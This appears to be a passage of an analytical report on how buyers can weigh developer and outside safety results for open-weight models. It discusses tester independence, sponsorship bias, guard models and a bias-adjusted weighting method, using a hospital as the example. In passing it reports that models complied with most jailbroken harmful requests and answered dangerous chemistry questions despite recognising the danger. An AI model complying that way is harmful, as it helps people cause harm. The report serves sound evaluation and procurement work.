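Few developers go this far. Paskov and colleagues found only one model family in 37 that met all four of their practices. They argue that most existing evaluation methods suit closed models and overlook the particular risks of open weights.

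### What the hospital needs to know

An ordinary business could reply that most of this doesn't affect it. If a hospital runs Granite with Guardian on its own servers for its own doctors, its discharge letters are no less safe because someone elsewhere has removed the safeguards from another copy. That copy matters to governments, and to IBM when it decides whether to release the weights, but the hospital mainly needs to know how Granite behaves with Guardian in place.

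That is a good argument for IBM's decision to test the two models together. It also suggests that HarmBench is the wrong test for this hospital. A doctor is unlikely to ask for help with a crime, but the model might add an allergy that isn't in the patient's notes. Guardian can check whether the documents supplied with a request support the claims in the reply. Padhi and colleagues report a score of 0.854 on tests of this kind of error, which means that, given one faulty reply and one sound one, Guardian rates the faulty one as riskier about 85% of the time. That score is more relevant to this hospital than the 0.03%, though the tests didn't use discharge letters.

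The hospital must also make sure that it is running the system it thinks it is. IBM cryptographically signs its Granite models, so a customer can check that a downloaded file is the one IBM released. An altered copy from another uploader would fail that check. The signature doesn't show whether Guardian is switched on, or whether the hospital's staff have set it to block so little that it has almost no effect.

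If the hospital fine-tunes Granite on its letters, it creates a modified copy. Suppose attacks had succeeded 1% of the time against Granite alone and Guardian had missed 3% of the harmful replies, which would give IBM's 0.03%. If fine-tuning raises the model's own rate to 10% and Guardian still misses only 3%, the rate for the whole system rises to 0.3%, ten times the published figure. The hospital won't know about the increase unless it tests the finished system again.

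## What makes a test independent

Signal65, Chatterbox Labs and MLCommons have all called their testing of AI models "independent", and IBM Research uses the same word for GuardBench, the European Commission's benchmark for guard models. The arrangements have little in common. Signal65 watched IBM test IBM's own model, Chatterbox Labs now belongs to an IBM subsidiary, and people who work for AI developers helped write MLCommons' benchmark.

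Strictly, an independent test is an outside test whose design, funding and publication the developer doesn't control. A commissioned test is an outside test or review paid for by the developer or by someone else with an interest in the result. Many real tests fit neither definition neatly, so a buyer can learn more by asking six questions:

- Who chose the tests? Leaving out a model's weak areas improves its results without changing a single score.
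- Who ran them? That person sets the temperature, the token limit and the judge.
- Who paid? A tester that hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle.
- Who could stop publication? If the developer could, the public may see only the good results.
- What does the tester sell? A company that sells locks gains when people worry about burglars.
- Could the developer train on the test? If so, the score may overstate how the model handles unfamiliar prompts.

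### Signal65's review of Granite 3.0

In February 2025, Signal65, a technology research and advisory firm, published a "validation" of Granite 3.0 in partnership with IBM. According to *IBM Granite Benchmarking and Enterprise Readiness* (Lewis, 2025), IBM ran the benchmarks on Granite and several rivals. Signal65 reviewed the published results and observed IBM's method to provide "an independent third-party evaluation of IBM's testing".

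An attentive observer can catch some problems this way. Signal65 could have noticed if IBM had shown Granite eight worked examples before each maths question and shown Llama none. It could also have spotted a score that IBM copied wrongly, and its presence would have made it harder for IBM to invent a score. But Lewis doesn't report repeating any test, or say how many runs Signal65 watched. An observer also can't tell whether IBM had privately tried ten versions of Granite beforehand, or whether the training data contained the test questions. Nor does having an observer reduce how often the judge misses harmful replies.

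IBM also had a lot of influence over the choice of tests. It had written 8 of the 15 cybersecurity tests, although Granite also beat the rivals closest to it in size on average on the public ones. The larger Granite models were compared with models from Google, Meta and Mistral, but not with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which Ai2 included in its own 2024 comparison. Lewis acknowledges that the list of rivals isn't exhaustive. The list also mistakenly gives 2 billion parameters for a Llama model that Lewis later lists with 3 billion, so it probably wasn't checked thoroughly.

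The safety results were mixed. On AttaQ, which IBM wrote, Granite models of every size beat similar-sized rivals in all seven categories. IBM then compared the 8-billion-parameter Granite with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on four benchmarks that others had written. Granite did best on BOLD and SALAD-Bench, but a rival beat it on CrowS-Pairs and ALERT. Lewis deserves credit for reporting both losses, but calls Granite's scores on those two tests "highly competitive" and concludes that the models are "uniquely suited for the enterprise", which two wins in four don't strongly support.

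The Granite 4.1 model card includes AttaQ and SALAD-Bench but neither of the benchmarks that Granite lost. IBM may have had good reasons for leaving those out, since it also left out BOLD, which Granite had won. BOLD and CrowS-Pairs are fairly old, but age doesn't explain why IBM kept SALAD-Bench and not ALERT, which came out in the same year.

Signal65 discloses that it does consulting and research for many technology companies, including those in the review, and that none of its employees hold shares in them. Lewis doesn't say whether IBM paid for this review. Given the partnership, a buyer should probably treat it as a commissioned review of developer-reported results.

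### IBM's terms with its testers

IBM was more open about paying its testers in its answers to Stanford CRFM. It pays two security companies, Cisco's Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some Granite models before release. Robust Intelligence provides an automated attack tool, and HiddenLayer attacked Granite's vision model by hand. IBM says it "has no control over the results" and that both companies report directly to IBM.

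Both statements can be true, because IBM can leave a finding unchanged and still keep it private. IBM doesn't say whether the testing companies may publish their findings, and it gave none of them to Stanford. Private testing can make a model safer, but a buyer who can't see the reports learns only that IBM paid for the tests.

IBM gave Salesforce and LMSYS, the academic group behind Chatbot Arena, free early access to Granite for their leaderboards. Both share the results privately with IBM, which can then decline to have them published. IBM doesn't say whether it has ever done so. Other companies used the same option to publish only selected Arena scores. A buyer who finds no leaderboard score for a Granite model therefore can't tell whether it scored badly or wasn't tested.

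Stanford CRFM's sample answer for developers describes a better arrangement. In it, the non-profit METR tests a model before release, without payment, and decides whether to publish and what to include. The developer only gets to review the results first. IBM still got the point for its own answer because the index gives points for disclosure.

Schellman, an outside auditing firm, had unusually deep access. It could see the data behind Granite while auditing IBM for certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. But MLCommons (2026) points out that such standards set procedural requirements and do not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. The audit therefore provides evidence about how IBM manages its work, but little about whether Granite will comply with a harmful request, such as one for a fake sick note.

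### How Chatterbox Labs joined IBM's group

Chatterbox Labs, which tested Amazon's Nova models, sells automated safety tests and guardrails. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, announced on 16 December 2025 that it had acquired the company. The purchase had already closed, according to CRN's *Red Hat Promises AI Safety Boost Through Chatterbox Labs Acquisition*. In its announcement, Red Hat still described what Chatterbox offers as "independent quantitative risk metrics".

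Chatterbox is still independent of Amazon in the sense that Amazon doesn't own it. It is no longer independent of IBM, so if IBM used Chatterbox's software to test Granite now, the score would be a developer-reported result. Chatterbox's parent company also has a model to sell that competes with Nova, which could make Chatterbox too harsh when it tests Nova. But Red Hat sells software for running any company's model, so it has little reason to drive customers towards Granite alone.

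A company that ranks developers and also works with them has a reason not to offend them. Chatterbox Labs announced in *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models* (2024) that Claude and Nova had made the most progress in its "independent" tests of eight categories of harm. It later worked with Amazon during the training of Nova 2. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, cites an earlier Chatterbox assessment as a demonstration of Nova's strength and describes Chatterbox's assessment as "unbiased". Battersby is Chatterbox's chief technology officer, and Dupuy works on Nova at Amazon. There is no sign that hopes of future work influenced the 2024 ranking.

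The arrangement does well on one of the six questions. After every major stage of Nova 2's training, the teams ran Chatterbox's software, which installs on the customer's own machines. Amazon's trainers received only general findings. The arrangement does worse on publication, because Dupuy and colleagues report no scores. Red Hat says it can't disclose particular attacks for security reasons. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain withholding an overall success rate.

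Red Hat plans to make Chatterbox's technology open source over time. Outsiders could then inspect how the tests work. If Red Hat released the prompts too, developers could train their models on them.

### Companies that sell defences

Cisco chose, ran and published its own attacks on eight open-weight models, so no developer could soften the results. But Cisco had a financial interest in finding weaknesses. It ran the tests with AI Validation, part of its AI Defense product, and concluded that organisations "must consider adopting advanced AI security solutions". It recommends guardrails that follow a whole conversation, real-time monitoring and regular red-teaming.

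Cisco's incentive to find high attack success rates doesn't make its results wrong. When its results agree with a developer's, the agreement is more convincing because their interests are opposed. OpenAI had a reason to report a low rate for gpt-oss-20b, yet its results for single prompts were close to Cisco's.

IBM is also a Cisco client, because it pays Robust Intelligence to attack Granite. Cisco may have left Granite out of the public study only because the model has a low profile, but including it would have meant publishing results about a client.

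Companies that sell comparisons rather than defences can also have ties to developers. Artificial Analysis (2026), which supplied the outside GPQA scores for Granite, launched a Cyber Index in September with four partners, including IBM and NVIDIA. The index measures how well agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. It combines three benchmarks, some of which came from partners. The partners' contributions don't affect the GPQA scores, but a buyer using the index to compare IBM's and NVIDIA's models should find out who wrote each benchmark.

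### A benchmark that developers helped to write

MLCommons is a non-profit under 501(c)(6), the section of US tax law for business leagues. TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reports that it has more than 125 members and affiliates. An open working group that included academics, campaigners and companies developed its AILuminate benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works. Ghosh is at NVIDIA, and the many co-authors include staff of Google, Meta, Intel and Cohere. People who build models know where the models fail, but their employers benefit if the benchmark misses those failures.

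As a precaution, MLCommons bought prompts from three suppliers, and the person who managed the selection didn't score the bids. Contracts stop the suppliers from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. Several judge models decide together whether a reply breaks the rules, partly because a single judge might favour its own developer's models. The published grades show no obvious favouritism. On MLCommons's original list, both of Anthropic's models did better than Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models, although the paper lists no Anthropic staff among its authors.

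MLCommons put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its list because of public interest, but companies that sponsored the work "had the option to be included", so a sponsor that expected a bad grade could stay out. Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether sponsors could see their grades before deciding.

MLCommons only partly prevents developers from training on its test. It keeps the 12,000 official prompts and the details of its judges secret, but developers can request another 12,000 prompts for practice. Both sets are random draws from the same pool, so a developer that trained on the practice set would probably improve its official grade without seeing an official prompt. MLCommons holds more prompts in reserve to detect this. It also discourages techniques that raise a score more than they improve safety, and can ban offenders permanently, although it relies partly on developers' own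 declarations.

Another rule forbids companies from advertising a grade for any system other than the one MLCommons tested. This matters for Mistral Large, which got "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output.

MLCommons has been fairly frank about the benchmark's weaknesses. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team behind an earlier version listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on those problems for AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues also list the precautions MLCommons did and didn't take. For example, it did not search the web for copies of its prompts.

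MLCommons's interests may be changing, however. In February 2026, it announced plans for "Benchmarking-as-a-Service", which would let developers use its private benchmarks while they build models. If fees from those developers become a large part of its income, it will be tempted to go easy on them, like any auditor that depends on a few big clients.

### Academics and governments

Academic groups usually choose their own tests and can publish without a developer's permission. But they have a career incentive to find attacks that work, since a new attack that breaks every model makes a better paper than one that fails. Some also depend on developers. IBM gave 66 academics in its joint laboratory with MIT subsidised access to Granite, and many of Chatbot Arena's critics worked for Cohere.

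Public academic benchmarks are also easy to train on. GuardBench appears independent on the other questions, but it mostly reuses existing datasets.

CAISI has no model to sell, but it serves American interests and is supposed to both test American models and help them succeed. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the government turned it into what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. NIST, which houses CAISI, lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's promise that CAISI will "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

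Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie). There is also some evidence that CAISI tests Chinese models fairly. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance, and it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Its comparisons between Chinese and American models still call for more caution than its rankings of Chinese models against one another.

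Government tests can involve commercial interests too. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry benchmark that the center developed with the company Scale AI. The 600 questions could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and the models Scale tested, about 30 in all, mostly answered even when they recognised the danger. Scale says it withheld the questions from developers so that models couldn't be trained on them. But IBM lists Scale among the companies that license training data to it, so Scale has customers among the developers such tests are meant to assess.

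The table applies the six questions to each kind of tester.

| Tester | Who chose the tests? | Who ran them? | Who paid? | Who could stop publication? | What does the tester sell? | Could the developer train on the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal65, Granite 3.0 | Apparently IBM | IBM, with Signal65 observing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Research and consulting | Yes |
| Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, Granite | Not disclosed | The two companies | IBM | Not disclosed; results go to IBM | AI security | Not disclosed |
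| Salesforce and LMSYS, early Granite | The leaderboards | The leaderboards | Not disclosed; IBM gave free access | IBM | Business software (Salesforce) | Partly, on similar prompts |
| Chatterbox Labs, Nova 2 | Chatterbox | Amazon and Chatterbox | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Safety tests and guardrails | On general findings, not prompts |
| Cisco, eight open models | Cisco | Cisco | Cisco | Cisco | Security software | Not disclosed |
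| MLCommons, AILuminate | A group that included developers | MLCommons | MLCommons and sponsors | Sponsors could stay out | Benchmarking for developers (planned) | On practice prompts, not official ones |
| Academic groups | The researchers | The researchers | Usually universities or grants, sometimes developers | Usually only the researchers | Usually nothing | Yes, once the test is public |
| CAISI | CAISI | CAISI | US government | US government | Nothing | On public tests, not private ones |

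No test in the table is independent on all six questions, and readers can correct for only some of the gaps. A buyer can ignore Cisco's sales pitch and use its numbers, but can't evaluate a report that only IBM has seen.

### Does sponsorship change the results?

Medical researchers have measured this problem best. Since the 1990s, they have compared thousands of industry-funded trials with other trials. In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. It found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). If half of the other studies were positive, about 66% of the industry-funded ones would be.

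Lundh and colleagues' 2017 update of the Cochrane review drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results to earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The closest parallel to a safety test is another finding from the 48-study review, reported in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms.

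The effect of industry funding varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had funded the work. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In surgery, five studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six found none.

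The 2012 Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other trials in risk of bias, the usual measure of how well researchers conducted a trial. One possible explanation was that sponsored researchers drew conclusions their data didn't justify. Sponsors can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug.

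This is a reason to doubt reviews like Signal65's. Someone who watched those drug trials might have found nothing wrong with the method, because the sponsor influenced the choice of comparison and the wording of the conclusion. A buyer who reads Lewis's review should therefore check most carefully which rivals it includes and how far its praise goes beyond what the scores support.

A buyer can't work out from the 1.32 figure how much to discount a favourable report. Suppose half of all models are safe, and unpaid testers approve 70% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. An approved model then has a 70% chance of being safe. If payment raises both approval rates by the same factor, to about 92% and 40%, that chance is still 70%. But if payment mainly raises the approval rate for unsafe models, and the rates become 75% and 57%, the total number of approvals is the same as with 92% and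 40%, but the chance falls to 57%.

The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. Repeating a drug trial takes years and new patients, but outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on Granite, so a sponsor who skews results is more likely to get caught. Most trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine. Signal65 doesn't say who paid for its review, and AI safety benchmarks differ too much for their scores to be pooled. A drug company nearly always wants a good result, but some of the money behind AI testing comes from companies that gain when a model fails, so sponsorship could push AI results in either direction.

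AI evaluation offers some indirect evidence about how a stake in the outcome affects reported results. Developers' GPQA scores mostly matched Epoch AI's, so their interest in a high score didn't visibly distort the number. It did visibly affect which Arena results they chose to publish. Paid studies don't always favor the sponsor, either. Ubicloud openly commissioned Superagent's safety study, in which every open-weight model did worse than Claude.

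Open weights would allow a cleaner study than is possible in medicine. Researchers could collect many test results for the same models on the same benchmarks, record who paid for each test, and compare the results. In medicine, part of the gap between company-funded and other trials may exist because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Using identical weights would rule out that explanation, so any remaining difference would have to come from the testers, their settings or their choice of what to publish.

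## How to combine developer and outside results

Suppose the hospital has chosen one open-weight model for its discharge letters. The developer reports that 4% of replies in its safety test were harmful, while an outside tester reports 12%. If the hospital relied only on the source it trusts more, it would ignore useful evidence. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a health service must choose a treatment based on a few flawed studies, and their methods apply fairly well here.

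### Decide what the number is for

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) starts with a precise target question. The hospital might ask what share of the letters this model drafts, with the hospital's own instructions and guard model, would contain something that could hurt a patient. Asking only how safe the model is would be too vague.

Turner and colleagues then imagine a flawless version of each study to separate two kinds of error. Internal bias is the difference between the real study's result and the flawless version's, and external bias is the difference between the flawless version's result and the answer to the target question. A judge that misses harmful replies causes internal bias. A perfectly run test on bomb recipes has no internal bias, but it has a lot of external bias if the hospital wants to know about drug doses. Different people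 can assess the two biases, so a statistician could look for faults in the testing while a pharmacist considers whether the prompts are relevant to discharge letters.

### Check that the results really conflict

Two results contradict each other only if they concern the same model version, hazard, attack and judge. When Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed attack studies, they recorded the model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and avoided comparing numbers from tests that measured different things.

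This step resolves several conflicts between developers' and outsiders' results. IBM measured its 0.03% jailbreak rate for Granite with a guard model, while Ai2's results, which imply a rate of about 14%, come from tests without one. DeepSeek V4 Pro helped with 0% of direct harmful requests and about 98% of those that came with a jailbreak. Both figures can be right, so it would be a mistake to average them to 49%. The hospital should work out which kind of request it expects, or keep the two numbers separate.

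Gautam and colleagues treat the scenarios, grading rules, probing model, judge and settings as a single measuring instrument. Changing any of them creates a new instrument, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. A buyer who only needs to choose between two models can partly avoid this problem by comparing their scores on one test, with the same judge and probing model for both.

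### Weight the results that remain

Even if the 4% and the 12% pass this check, each is an estimate with two sources of uncertainty. Random error comes from chance in choosing prompts and sampling replies, and it shrinks as the tester adds prompts. Bias comes from things like a lenient judge or training on similar questions, and adding prompts does not reduce it.

For each result, let y be the reported rate, b the bias the buyer expects, s² the random variance and v² the variance of the bias, meaning how unsure the buyer is about b. The weight is:

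w = 1 / (s² + v²)

The combined estimate is the weighted average of the corrected results, and its standard deviation follows from the weights:

estimate = Σ w(y − b) / Σ w

standard deviation = 1 / √(Σ w)

This is a simplified form of Turner and colleagues' method, which also includes a variance term for disagreement that the bias estimates don't explain. That term is zero in the example below.

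The numbers in this example are invented. The developer got harmful replies to 4% of about 400 prompts, so its random error is about 1 point. The hospital thinks the developer tuned the model on similar prompts and used a lenient judge. Its best guess is that the figure is 4 points too low, so b is −4 and the corrected rate is 8%. It is very unsure of this guess, so it puts the total standard deviation at 6 points. The outside tester got harmful replies to 12% of about 200 prompts. The hospital expects no bias in this result but isn't certain, so it puts the total standard deviation at 5 points.

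The weights are 1/36 for the developer's result and 1/25 for the outside result. The combined estimate is (8/36 + 12/25) / (1/36 + 1/25), or about 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The outside result gets about 59% of the total weight and the developer's gets 41%.

The hospital then runs 300 prompts of its own and finds 21 harmful replies, or 7%, with a random error of 1.5 points. Adding this result lowers the estimate to about 7.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The hospital's test gets 87% of the weight, even though it is no larger than the developer's, because the hospital assumed that a test of its own system had no bias.

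Whether the extra test was worth running depends on the highest rate the hospital would accept. If that limit is 10%, the chance that the model qualifies is about 46% based on the first two results, assuming normally distributed errors. The hospital's own test raises that to about 97%. If the limit is 25%, the published results were already enough.

### How far the guesses matter

The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. Standard deviations, in points, are in brackets.

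| Assumption | Developer and outside test | With the hospital's own test |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 10.4% (3.8) | 7.4% (1.4) |
| Developer's figure is as likely to be too high as too low | 8.7% (3.8) | 7.2% (1.4) |
| Developer's figure is 8 points too low | 12.0% (3.8) | 7.6% (1.4) |
| Outside figure is 4 points too high | 8.0% (3.8) | 7.1% (1.4) |
| Developer's figure has no bias, only random error | 4.3% (1.0) | 5.1% (0.8) |
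| Hospital's own test may be biased by about 3 points either way | 10.4% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.5) |

Before the hospital runs its own test, its assumptions about bias can move the estimate from 4.3% to 12.0%. After the test, changing the expected size of the developer's bias has little effect. Claiming too much certainty distorts the estimate more. If the hospital treats the developer's figure as free of bias, that figure outweighs the outside result and pulls the estimate down to 5.1%, even after the hospital's own test. The hospital should also allow for error in its own test, since its staff may write unrepresentative prompts or misjudge replies.

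The formula assumes that the developer's and the outsider's errors are independent. If both used the same judge, they probably share some of its mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the standard deviation of the first combined estimate would be 4.7 points instead of 3.8. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own analysis and expect that it led them to give the studies too much weight.

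### Where the bias figures come from

The method's main weakness is that the bias terms are judgements. In *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, Villner and Bottai (2025) list expert opinion, outside data and statistical modelling as sources for these terms. They warn that when experts are wrong, the adjusted result repeats their mistakes.

Turner and colleagues relied on opinion to estimate bias when they reanalysed eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. For each possible bias, four assessors marked on a scale a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the truth as not. A hospital could do the same. If an assessor's range for the developer's 4% ran from 2 points too high to 10 points too low, the expected bias would be 4 points with a standard deviation of about 6, as in the example.

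The adjustment shifted the estimated effect of the injection by only about 10%, but almost tripled its variance. Using each assessor's opinions separately gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, where anything below 1 favours the injection. The four assessors were the paper's authors, so outsiders might have disagreed more. Even so, comparing assessors is a good way to test whether a decision depends on one person's suspicions. The hospital could ask four or five people to write down their ranges, ideally before they see the scores.

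It would be better to base the bias terms on data. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines expert opinion with evidence from earlier reviews on how biased trials with particular flaws tend to be. Nobody has a comparable collection of evidence for AI safety tests. The closest evidence is the gap of roughly 2 to 5 points between OpenAI's and Cisco's single-prompt results for gpt-oss-20b, but that is one model from one developer, and the two tests weren't identical.

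Turner and colleagues advise against weighting results by quality scores, because many of the items may have nothing to do with bias and a score ignores the direction of bias. For example, a buyer could give each tester a score out of six from the questions about independence. A security company's interest in finding failures and a developer's interest in hiding them would each lower that score by one point, although they push the results in opposite directions.

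The formula also can't correct for results that nobody published. Turner and colleagues say analysts should deal with selective reporting before adjusting for anything else. For Granite 4.2, a buyer has no safety score from IBM to put into the formula.

An obvious objection is that this method presents guesses as calculations. Turner and colleagues reply that people who discard some studies and treat the rest as perfect are making even stronger judgements. Someone who lets an outside test overrule the developer has in effect given the developer's figure a weight of zero. That may be the right choice, but a buyer who uses the formula has to state it openly, so a colleague can challenge it. The reply is persuasive as long as the hospital reports the whole table, not just "7.4%".

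### When a test finds no failures

The weighting formula doesn't work if the hospital's test finds no harmful replies, because the usual estimate of random variance is then zero and the test would get infinite weight. Medical researchers use the rule of three in such cases. If none of n independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The rule gives the failure rate at which a result with no failures would have only a 5% chance. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is more than about 30. After 300 letters without a dangerous error, the hospital can rule out rates much above 1%. If it sends 2,000 letters a month, these could still include 20 dangerous ones. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 letters without a dangerous error.

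*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the hospital's judge catches only 80% of dangerous letters, the limit after 300 letters rises from 1% to 1.25%. Repeated prompts also provide less evidence than new ones. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 replies, but if the model answers each prompt much the same way each time, the hospital has only about 30 independent trials and a limit near 10%.

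The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 60 of the 300 letters concerned children, the limit for children's letters is 5%. This limit is the highest rate that fits the data, and the true rate may be far lower.

The rule doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and that each has the same, independent chance of failure. An attacker tries unusual prompts, learns from each refusal and reuses whatever works. A clean record on direct requests, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, therefore doesn't show how well a model withstands jailbreaks.

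A tester can still use the rule to a limited extent by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 60 skilled people each spend a day attacking the system separately and all of them fail, the hospital could say that at most about 5% of similar people would succeed in a day. That figure doesn't cover someone who spends a month on the attack, and it no longer applies once anyone publishes a new jailbreak.

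### Which claims need which check

A hospital can't test everything a developer says. It should accept a claim on the developer's word if the developer has little reason or opportunity to mislead, rerun the developer's test if that would expose the likely errors, and look for an independent test if a rerun would repeat those errors.

| Developer's claim | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and indemnity terms | Accept | The text binds the developer, and the buyer can read it |
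| Size and architecture | Accept | Anyone can inspect the downloaded files |
| A weakness or a missing test | Accept | The developer gains nothing by inventing one |
| How the developer ran its tests | Accept | The developer knows its own procedure best |
| A score on a public test with right answers | Rerun | It is cheap, and also reveals faults in the buyer's setup |
| A safety score on public prompts | Rerun, and check some replies by hand | The settings and the judge can change the score |
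| Few refusals of harmless requests | Rerun with the buyer's own requests | What counts as harmless depends on the work |
| No test questions in the training data | Independent test with new questions | A rerun would reproduce the inflated score |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, with or without a guard | Independent test | The developer decides how hard to attack and when to stop |
| Safer than similar models | Independent test | The developer picks the rivals and the benchmarks |
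| Little use for weapons or hacking | Independent test by specialists | Most buyers can't judge the answers |

Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a developer's system card can be authoritative about the procedure the developer says it used without being independent evidence that the model is safer than others. A test that the hospital designs, pays for and controls counts as independent of the developer, so the hospital can do some of the independent testing itself.

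The harm an error could cause also matters. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is about how much testing EU regulators may demand from developers. Under EU law, a requirement must serve its purpose, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose burdens that clearly outweigh its benefits. A buyer could apply the same standard to its own tests. If the buyer needs a model for discharge letters, rerunning a maths benchmark is pointless, however cheap it is, but the risk of a wrong dose could justify paying pharmacists to read 300 drafts.

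### Official guidance for buyers

US federal agencies have the most detailed official instructions. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to test proposed AI systems before buying them, to the greatest extent practicable. Contracts must also let agencies keep evaluating a system after buying it. In their own evaluations, agencies must use data they define themselves. The vendor shouldn't have access to this data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use.

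In Turner's terms, secrecy reduces internal bias and realistic data reduces external bias, so OMB's rules favour the kind of test given 87% of the weight in the example. OMB also lets vendors do the testing where most appropriate, provided agencies monitor it closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce. This resembles the "rerun" category, although OMB doesn't sort claims by how far a rerun could settle them.

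OMB asks for less in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which concerns truthfulness and political neutrality more than harmful replies. Agencies must request documents such as model cards and may ask for vendors' evaluation results and methods. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The defence department has since turned the memo into contract language. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials may ask for more information depending on a system's use and risk, and contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that may break the rules.

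The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went further in October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government reserves the right to run its own automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to stop using the model at any time. GSA is also working with CAISI on evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

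Technical bodies give more advice on how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft guide to setting objectives, running benchmarks and reporting results. NIST wants the guide to inform purchases as well as research. Evaluation bodies from ten governments, counting the EU as one, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They tell outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, test under conditions that match real use, and compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample.

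This advice fits the first steps of the method well, but the network's guide covers neither attack testing nor the interpretation of results. Neither OMB memo explains what an agency should do when its own results disagree with the vendor's. NIST comes closer in AI 800-3, a separate report on statistical models addressed to buyers among others. These statistical models give a better estimate of the uncertainty in a benchmark score, which would help with the random variance in the formula, but a buyer would still have to supply the bias variance.

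Other projects may make independent results easier to find. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from models, though it is starting with models that process images as well as text. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments.

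Free open-weight models can be exempt from some of these rules. OMB's memo on unbiased AI exempts language models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source licence, and OMB says only that agencies should set up due diligence procedures before using them. An agency that downloads Granite under Apache 2.0 would probably fall under this exemption. With no sales contract, it couldn't demand test results from IBM, so it would have to rely on what IBM and others have published and on its own tests.
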